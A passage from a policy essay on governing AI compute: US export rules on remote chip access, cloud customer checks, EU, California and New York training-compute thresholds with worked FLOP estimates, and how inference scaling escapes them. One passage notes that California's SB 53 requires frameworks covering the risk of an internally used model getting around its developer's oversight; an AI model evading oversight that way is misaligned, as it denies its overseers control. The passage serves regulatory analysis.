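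The best answer is that section 744.24 regulates chips, not the service. The license covers sending a chip to a data center or changing an installed chip's use, and BIS has long restricted exports by end use. This argument is strong when a server maker is about to ship to a center with large Chinese customers. It is much weaker when an operator lawfully installed its chips years ago and has since only accepted a new tenant, because the "transfer" is then just providing the service that BIS used to call unregulated.

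The reinterpretation of the 2023 control looks even harder to defend. BIS says in the preamble that this control was never limited to buyers and users who physically received the chips, and tells companies that violated it to report themselves. National Law Review describes this as a retroactive ban on renting to Chinese companies. As recently as January 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that BIS did not consider cloud services exports. A company that relied on that view would have a good argument against a penalty for its past conduct, even if a court upheld the rule for the future.

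WilmerHale sees evidence that the government was also divided over whether to issue the rule, because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed the agency to issue it.

Congress may soon provide a clearer legal basis for controlling remote access. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions to the pending AI Overwatch Act that target Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centers. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act had changed little in the final negotiations. If the provisions give BIS power over remote access itself, they will settle most of the dispute where China is concerned. If they only restrict new shipments to certain data centers, the question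 about chips already installed will remain.

Data centers may comply even if they think BIS would lose in court, because the agency controls their supply of chips. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) describes a May 2025 warning from BIS that it might blacklist foreign companies for training models that could support Chinese military intelligence, even if the companies had not violated the regulations. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or new license requirements.

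### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Section 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States. Chips in Virginia, for example, have never been exported, so a Chinese company can rent them without anyone needing a license under this section. BIS had earlier tried to address American cloud companies by other means.

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the customers' ultimate owners, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer's work could train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The identity checks came from a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rented American servers, and the reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110. BIS had not finalized the proposal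 by January 2025, when the government revoked Executive Order 14110 and so removed the basis for the AI reports.

The proposal resembled a plan that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had published in 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from banks, which must know whose money they handle. A provider would keep records, check any customer who wanted enough compute to develop a frontier model, and report high-risk customers to the government. The compute threshold for these checks would change with the technology.

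Egan and Heim thought renting out compute gave governments better control than selling chips. Once a government lets a chip leave the country, it can hardly reverse that decision. A provider can give a customer exactly the amount of compute the rules allow and suspend access at any time. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with training, but suspending access is at least as useful against a system that is already running.

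*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and six others, develops this into a general account of compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. A provider can protect models and infrastructure from theft (as a securer), keep records that show the government who uses large amounts of compute, check customers' claims about their work (as a verifier), and restrict or cut off those who break the rules (as an enforcer). Heim and his co-authors argue that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. Information they mostly have already can indicate how much compute a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference.

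Section 744.24 requires foreign data centers to keep records, know who their customers are, and refuse service when they lack a required license. It requires much less verification. Verification is most clearly needed for the recommender exception, since a video company may run its ranking system and its video generator on the same cluster under one contract.

### Ownership, splitting and finished models

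Customer checks are only as reliable as the information about who controls the customer. Somebody can set up a company in one country, own it through a company in another, and put a friend's name on the documents. The supplier relies on the data center, which relies on papers the customer provided. Even large, well-known buyers can raise doubts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

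Defenders of customer checks can reply that rentals this large are hard to hide. At $30,000 each, 758 H100s are worth about $23 million, and a long rental leaves contracts and payments that an investigator can follow. The presumption of knowledge also gives suppliers a reason to turn down customers whose ownership they cannot establish. Customer checks should make evasion slower and more expensive for ordinary companies, though they will not stop a patient intelligence service.

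Splitting the capacity among providers is a more serious problem. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centers and have 3,500 in all, with no single operator above the trigger. The provision on linked data centers may not help, because the five operators share nothing and may not know of each other. Training one model across all five sites would be slower, because links between distant sites are slow, and connecting the clusters to do it might also make them "linked" data centers.

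Agents do not need those links, because five groups of agents can work on five parts of a project and exchange a few pages of text over any internet connection. Splitting the work is therefore a much easier way around a limit on running models than around a limit on training them. The obvious remedy is for providers to report large customers to one authority, which can add up the figures, as in Egan and Heim's plan. Section 744.24 leaves each supplier and operator to make its own calculation, although BIS can notify a customer's suppliers if it has intelligence about that customer.

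A customer can also avoid renting chips. Many developers offer their finished models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive the answers. A Chinese company that builds agents this way benefits from advanced chips without being assigned any. BIS partly anticipated this by including customers who provide models to companies from listed countries, but the provision does not cover models that run in the United States. Even abroad, thousands of customers may share the same chips, so aggregate TPP is a poor measure of what any one of them uses.

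The usual reply is that an API customer receives only answers, cannot copy the model's weights, and loses access when the developer closes its account. That makes the developer a more promising point of control than the owner of the data center. The developer already counts each customer's tokens for billing, and every request an agent makes passes through its servers.

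## Thresholds on training compute that trigger reporting and safety duties

A government can also regulate a model's developer before the model has any customers. The European Union and California both do this by setting a threshold for training compute. The developer calculates how much compute its model used, and if the total exceeds the threshold, the developer must assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, among other duties.

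### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires developers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, to document the models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce text, speech, images or video. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech does not count, however much compute was used to train it.

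The more important threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as having "systemic risk", meaning that it could seriously affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

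A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually know beforehand because they reserve compute months ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start pre-training, the long run on a large amount of data that gives a model its general abilities. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total while it continues developing the model, because any further training it does counts toward the same total.

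### What goes into the total

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which the Commission interprets as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used after pre-training.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The compute used to generate it counts toward the total, even for data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. As written, the exemption seems to let a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

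The Commission's list does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns to favor the approaches that scored well. But the general rule counts any compute that directly updates the model's weights, which covers most reinforcement learning compute because the attempts are part of what improves the model. Developers may leave out the compute used to train a separate scoring model.

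Developers may also leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught their staff something. The exemption for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is more questionable. The compute that trained the large model does not count toward the small model's total, so a distilled model can be more capable than its total suggests.

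The calculation counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length, whereas US export rules give an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

### A worked estimate

Take an invented model with 50 billion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens. The training formula gives its pre-training compute:

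6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the European line. But suppose some of those tokens were synthetic. The developer used a larger private model, with 200 billion active parameters, to write 4 trillion tokens and kept only the best quarter. Generating text is inference, so the factor is 2:

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

After pre-training, the developer used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 5 trillion tokens of attempts, at a factor of 2, and then trained on them, at a factor of 6:

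(2 + 6) × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s working at 40% of peak speed could perform in about a month. This total is about 110 times the threshold for general-purpose models, just above the threshold for systemic risk, and about a ninth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

With an error of 30% either way, the true figure could be anywhere between 7.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. Whether a developer near the threshold has to notify anyone can therefore depend on the estimation method it chooses. The error matters less for the largest models, whose training compute is far above 10²⁵.

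### When another company changes the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model only if the change is significant, which it judges by whether the extra training used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

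For the invented model, a third of the original training compute is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 12 trillion tokens. Few companies would train somebody else's model that much, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. If the original model was classed as posing systemic risk, a company whose modification meets the test takes on all the duties for systemic risk.

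A company can turn a chatbot model into an agent just by writing software around it. This uses no training compute, so the one-third test does not apply, even though the software may greatly change what the model can do in the world.

### Contesting the classification

A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It must support this with evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not proof that the risk is absent. The duties apply unless and until the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument.

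The meaning of "most advanced" changes over time, and the Commission judges it as of the date of the notice. A model that could not escape the classification in 2025 might therefore escape it in 2027. This gives the law some flexibility while the compute threshold stays fixed, but only to release weaker models above the threshold. To classify stronger models below it, the Commission has to use its power to designate models individually.

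### What follows in Europe

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

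The duties apply for the model's whole life, including while people are using it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at a July 2026 meeting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, told signatories that evidence of how people use a model can inform its risk assessment. A developer may therefore have to study its running agents because of the compute it used for training, although the threshold does not depend on how many agents are running.

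These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into line. The EU delayed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

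In late August 2026, the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 reported in October that officials were reviewing the answers. The questions do not mean any of the companies broke the law.

The Act's treatment of models that developers use only internally is less clear. Most of the duties apply to models "placed on the market". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer can put a model into service for purely internal purposes without placing it on the market, unless the model has systemic risk. That suggests the Act does apply to a frontier model that only its developer's staff use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company whose agents use an unreleased model to help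 design the next one could claim that this is research, and the argument is plausible enough that a regulator who disagreed might have to win in court.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States set a national threshold before Europe did, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The main threshold was 10²⁶ operations. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to tell the government about their current and planned work on models above it, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

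The order separately required reports on large clusters, meaning machines in a single data center that were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that rate takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or about 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. The order counted operations regardless of bit length, so 50,000 would probably have been enough to trigger the duty.

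Heim and Koessler point out that this second trigger concerned the possession of hardware that can run models as well as train them. A cluster at the threshold could in principle run 20 million agents like those in the earlier H200 example, though this figure does not account for slow memory. The government would have learned from the reports where such capacity was, but not how it was being used.

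In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting both kinds of report every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

### California and New York

State laws now impose some of these duties. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European guidelines, by contrast, do not name reinforcement learning.

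Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so it covers a developer even before total training compute passes 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 does not require developers to give notice when a model passes the threshold.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The revenue test spares small companies, but a new laboratory that has raised billions from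 investors and sold almost nothing could also train a model with well over 10²⁶ operations and owe only the lighter duties.

One of the lighter duties is to report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. According to the same analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The state therefore relies mainly on what companies publish and on legally protected whistleblowers.

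The California Legislature's *SB 53* deals with internal use more directly than the AI Act does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Their published frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. These are among the few legal duties anywhere that concern agents working inside the company that built them. They require developers to assess risk but don't limit how much compute those agents use.

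New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor negotiated changes to bring it closer to California's law, and it now uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

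The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a long moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and developers have to comply with the state law in the meantime.

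| Rule | Trigger | Unit | Main duties | Status | Inference and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Cumulative training FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Ordinary inference does not count; internal use is partly unclear |
| Executive Order 14110, models | More than 10²⁶ | Training operations | Report plans, security and red-team results | Revoked January 2025 | Inference did not count |
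| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ | Operations per second | Report the cluster | Revoked January 2025 | Covered hardware that could also run models |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Cumulative training operations | Publish a framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 | Inference does not count; large developers report on risks from internal use |
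| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ and revenue above $500 million | Training operations | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Inference does not count |

### The case for a first filter

A regulator would prefer to know directly whether a model is dangerous, but the best evidence arrives late. A model can't be tested before it exists, and nobody knows in advance how many users it will attract. The amount of training compute can be estimated earlier, because the developer has to plan and pay for it before the run begins.

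Heim and Koessler add that total training compute is easy to calculate and that a compute provider can check it. They also note that it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. A developer can always stay under the threshold by using less compute, but its model will normally be weaker, which is roughly what the regulator wants.

The argument depends on a link between compute and capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but its practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. Regulators can therefore use compute to identify models that probably deserve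 attention, but not to determine which particular abilities those models have.

Both papers therefore recommend using thresholds to start an inquiry and leaving the choice of restrictions to later tests. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the regulator could lift them if they proved unnecessary. The AI Act follows this plan fairly closely. SB 53 uses its threshold mainly to determine who must publish and report.

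Unlike both laws, Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. This is partly because fine-tuning normally took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes the total inconvenient to track. Under their method, the invented model above would stay below 10²⁵ FLOP.

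Research cited in the proposal weakens its case for counting only pre-training compute. The research found that later improvements can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. A regulator who ignored them would save some paperwork but could miss much of what made the model capable. The proposal's figures also date from 2024, and its case gets weaker as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Even the broader European count leaves out the compute a finished model uses to work through a problem, although that compute can also improve its results.

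### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Better training methods achieve the same result with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that, for both language models and image classifiers, these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace has held, there have been slightly more than three doublings in the 30 months since the EU adopted the AI Act, and a developer could now match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2024 with about 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the Act's threshold.

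Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute is meanwhile growing about fourfold a year, which would make the largest runs 32 times larger over the same 30 months. Many more models therefore cross the threshold, even though most of them are no longer among the most advanced.

Models are passing these thresholds quickly. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models that had passed 10²⁵. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had passed 10²⁶. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the European threshold within months. Such counts involve some guesswork because many developers do not publish their training compute.

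People who agree that the 10²⁵ threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the EU had missed a chance to raise the "outdated" figure (Euronews, 2025). Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to identify only the most advanced models. But if the purpose is to find every model that could help someone make a weapon, better training methods are a reason to lower it, because less compute is then needed to reach the same dangerous ability, and that ability is no less dangerous when competitors' models improve.

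The AI Act's wording supports raising the threshold, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But models with an ability that justified close supervision in 2025 could then escape supervision in 2028 only because the ability had become common. Society might have adapted by then, for instance by fixing the software flaws that such models can find. A regulator should want evidence of that adaptation before exempting the models.

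A lower threshold has drawbacks too. It would cover companies with little money for lawyers and testing, and it would give the AI Office more notices to read. Combining a compute threshold with capability tests would help, because the regulator could quickly exempt harmless models. Heim and Koessler accept such combinations, but warn that capability tests are harder to carry out and come later.

The European Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. It would do this through a delegated act, which Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of July 27, 2026, still gives 10²⁵, but the law requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's *Recital 111* also calls for benchmarks to supplement the number.

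LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Companies planning a training run have some reason to welcome the delay, since they need to know which rules will apply when the run ends.

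Under Executive Order 14110, the Secretary of Commerce could have changed both of the order's triggers without a vote in Congress. California's procedure is slower because only the legislature can change the law's definitions, though the state's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes.

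## Compute spent after training, and why training thresholds miss it

Raising or lowering a training threshold changes which models it covers, but it still counts only the compute used before the developer finishes the model. A finished model can do better work with more compute while it runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the European, American and British regimes attaches a duty to that compute.

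### How a running model gains ability

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so spending more compute on a hard question means having it write more tokens. It can write one long attempt or many separate ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling.

In a long attempt, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can break a problem into pieces, notice a mistake and try something else. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models to work this way at length. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times the training compute to match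 these models on some science and mathematics tests.

Parallel scaling mostly means trying again. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If its attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary fact may fail every time. Somebody also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy if a computer can test the result, as with a program or a formal proof, and hard for a business plan. Taking the most common answer needs no test, but fails when that answer is wrong.

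Search combines long and repeated attempts. The system extends several partial solutions, drops the ones that look weak and puts more work into the rest. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against each other, for AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its trained network scored 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same network scored 5,185, far above any human.

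Agents also use tools and can divide work among copies of a model. One copy can split up a project, several others can work on the parts, and another can test the results. This works best when the parts don't depend on each other. It also uses more tokens in total, since every copy has to read its own instructions and files. Ansari argues that an agent's ability comes from the software around the model as much as from the model itself.

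### Where the returns flatten

On many tests, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same number of points to accuracy, so each further point takes more compute than the last. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues try to explain this pattern mathematically.

While a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, Ruiloba Portilla used public test results to look for the point where writing more tokens stops improving a model's scores. He used four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics, very hard expert questions, and reasoning about long documents. He sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. For models from every half-year he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens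 and then leveled off. On most of the tests, newer models leveled off at higher token counts.

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by training compute, and those with more scored higher at every token budget. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He describes this as a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but his two token counts differ only about 14-fold.

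Even a factor of 14 probably overstates the extra inference compute, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. If developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. It would then need less than five times as much inference compute to get the same score.

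The benefit of extra tokens depends heavily on the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and training the larger one took about nine times as much compute. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra tokens help small models mainly on easier tasks.

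These results are limited because most of the training figures for closed models are estimates, and the curves mix different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. The curves also leave out repeated sampling, which could keep improving a system's results after a single attempt stops improving. Ord points to OpenAI's o3 model, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's small o1-mini without its performance leveling off. But o3 was also a better model, so extra inference cannot explain all of the improvement.

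### How laboratories divide their compute

Developers rarely publish how many operations they use for each activity, so the best evidence comes from their spending. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, while *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that it spent about $5 billion on research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly half and half. Anthropic filed its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses them to estimate the company's split.

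| Developer and period | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 26% | About 74% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 51% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 fit the estimate fairly well. Zitron (2026) first reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. According to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, the company's cost of revenue, which includes running models for customers, was $7.5 billion, and $10.59 billion of its research spending went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of compute. Both figures may include costs other than compute.

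Anthropic's spending on serving customers more than doubled, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, even though its share of the total fell, and the company said demand exceeded the compute it had. The other column also includes a great deal of inference, because models run inference when they attempt tasks during reinforcement learning and when Anthropic's own staff use agents. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the 66% this accounts for.

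The final training run, which makes up most of what a threshold counts, is a small part of a developer's total compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training spending in 2024, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. For OpenAI, that is about 7% of all its compute spending that year. A rule that also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European one does, would count somewhat more.

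Inference for customers uses far more compute than the thresholds. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Half of those chips, running at a tenth of their peak speed, would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 32 hours.

### Ord on inference in deployment

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, wrote his analysis soon after reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. He considers what would happen if developers put additional compute into inference instead. The effects depend on whether they use that inference for users' tasks after release or as part of the training process.

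For inference after release he offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP. Its training compute is well below the European threshold, but its performance would match that of a model trained with more than sixty times the threshold.

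Ruiloba Portilla thinks his curves weaken this example, and they do, but only by casting doubt on whether a model can use 10,000 times the tokens before it stops improving. Ord acknowledges that many methods level off earlier and says developers are quickly finding ways to make them level off later. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply a rate of about 0.86, which favors inference slightly more than Ord's 0.7.

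Some of the consequences he describes would make AI easier to manage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies. If each copy needed 100 times as much inference, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies, or the same number far more slowly. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see demonstrations, before companies used them widely.

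Expensive inference would also make weights less important. Someone who stole a model or downloaded an open-weight one would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay to run it. Ord therefore expects open-weight models to become less useful and less dangerous.

Other consequences would make regulation harder. Training works best in one place, whereas inference can run at many sites, so a government that watched only the largest data centers would see less of the industry. The government would also have less to offer developers in exchange for cooperation, because they would depend less on quick approval for a huge power supply at a single site.

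High prices may not provide protection for long. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about 13 months. The estimate is very uncertain, and averaging his data another way, with an outlier removed, gives a factor of 27 a year. Even so, an open-weight model that is too expensive for most criminals to run this year could be affordable two years later.

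### Ord on inference inside training

Developers can also use inference inside training, by letting a model reason at length, keeping its best work and training the next model on it. If this only supplies more good training data, pre-training runs can start growing again, and a training threshold still keeps much of its meaning.

A more powerful version repeats the process many times, as AlphaGo Zero did. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose better moves than its network would have chosen alone. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves that search had found, which made the next search stronger. Within three days the program won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. It went on improving for 40 days.

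A language model might improve in the same way, by learning to answer directly where it previously needed long reasoning. Ord does not claim this will work. Progress could stop early or each round could take too long, and most useful tasks are harder to score than a game of Go. But if it did work, the ability would be in the weights, and running the finished model would take little compute. Stolen or published weights would then be as dangerous as ever, and the developer could run very many copies on the day training finished.

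The European count includes most of this compute because it covers synthetic data and the attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning. A developer that trained a new model in every round might still try to use the distillation exemption to leave out the compute used to train the earlier models.

Ord worries most about secrecy, because a company could improve its models over many rounds before outsiders saw any of them. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the threshold, so Ord goes too far in saying that the Act requires oversight only once a model is deployed. Still, it is uncertain how far the Act applies to models that never leave the company. Ord recommends that developers disclose what their best models can do and what they plan to build next.

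Both kinds of inference have grown since he wrote, and the spending figures do not separate them. Training compute has become a less reliable sign of progress. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although Epoch also gave reasons to expect training runs to grow again.

### Other gaps in the count

Extra inference is one of several ways to make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also describes fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it. Better rules for counting training compute can cover much of this. Pistillo and Villalobos think the EU's "cumulative" total would probably include both the original training and the training after enlargement. Executive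 Order 14110 left the question unclear. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered an enlarged model only if the original was already above the threshold. But no rule for counting training compute can cover extra inference, because it involves no training.

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objected to compute thresholds more generally, and Cohere summarized her case that year in *The Limits of Thresholds*. She argues that a regulator using a threshold has to assume that compute indicates ability and that ability indicates risk, and she considers both assumptions weak. By contrast, doctors can use low birth weight as a warning sign because good evidence connects it to harm. Better data, better model designs and later improvements all raise a model's ability without much more training. Risk also depends on what the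 training data contained, what safety work the developer did and where people use the model. A fixed threshold encourages developers to stay just below it and draws regulators' attention away from harms that smaller models already cause.

Cohere gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beating Falcon with 180 billion. These examples compare size, which is a poor guide to training compute, and the winner is usually newer. They are better evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date than that compute does not matter among models of the same period. Cohere also objected in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but by the following summer dozens had.

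*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A regulator relying on training thresholds could end up with a long list of ordinary models and still miss a smaller one that somebody runs with a very large amount of inference compute.

### How well the defense of thresholds holds up

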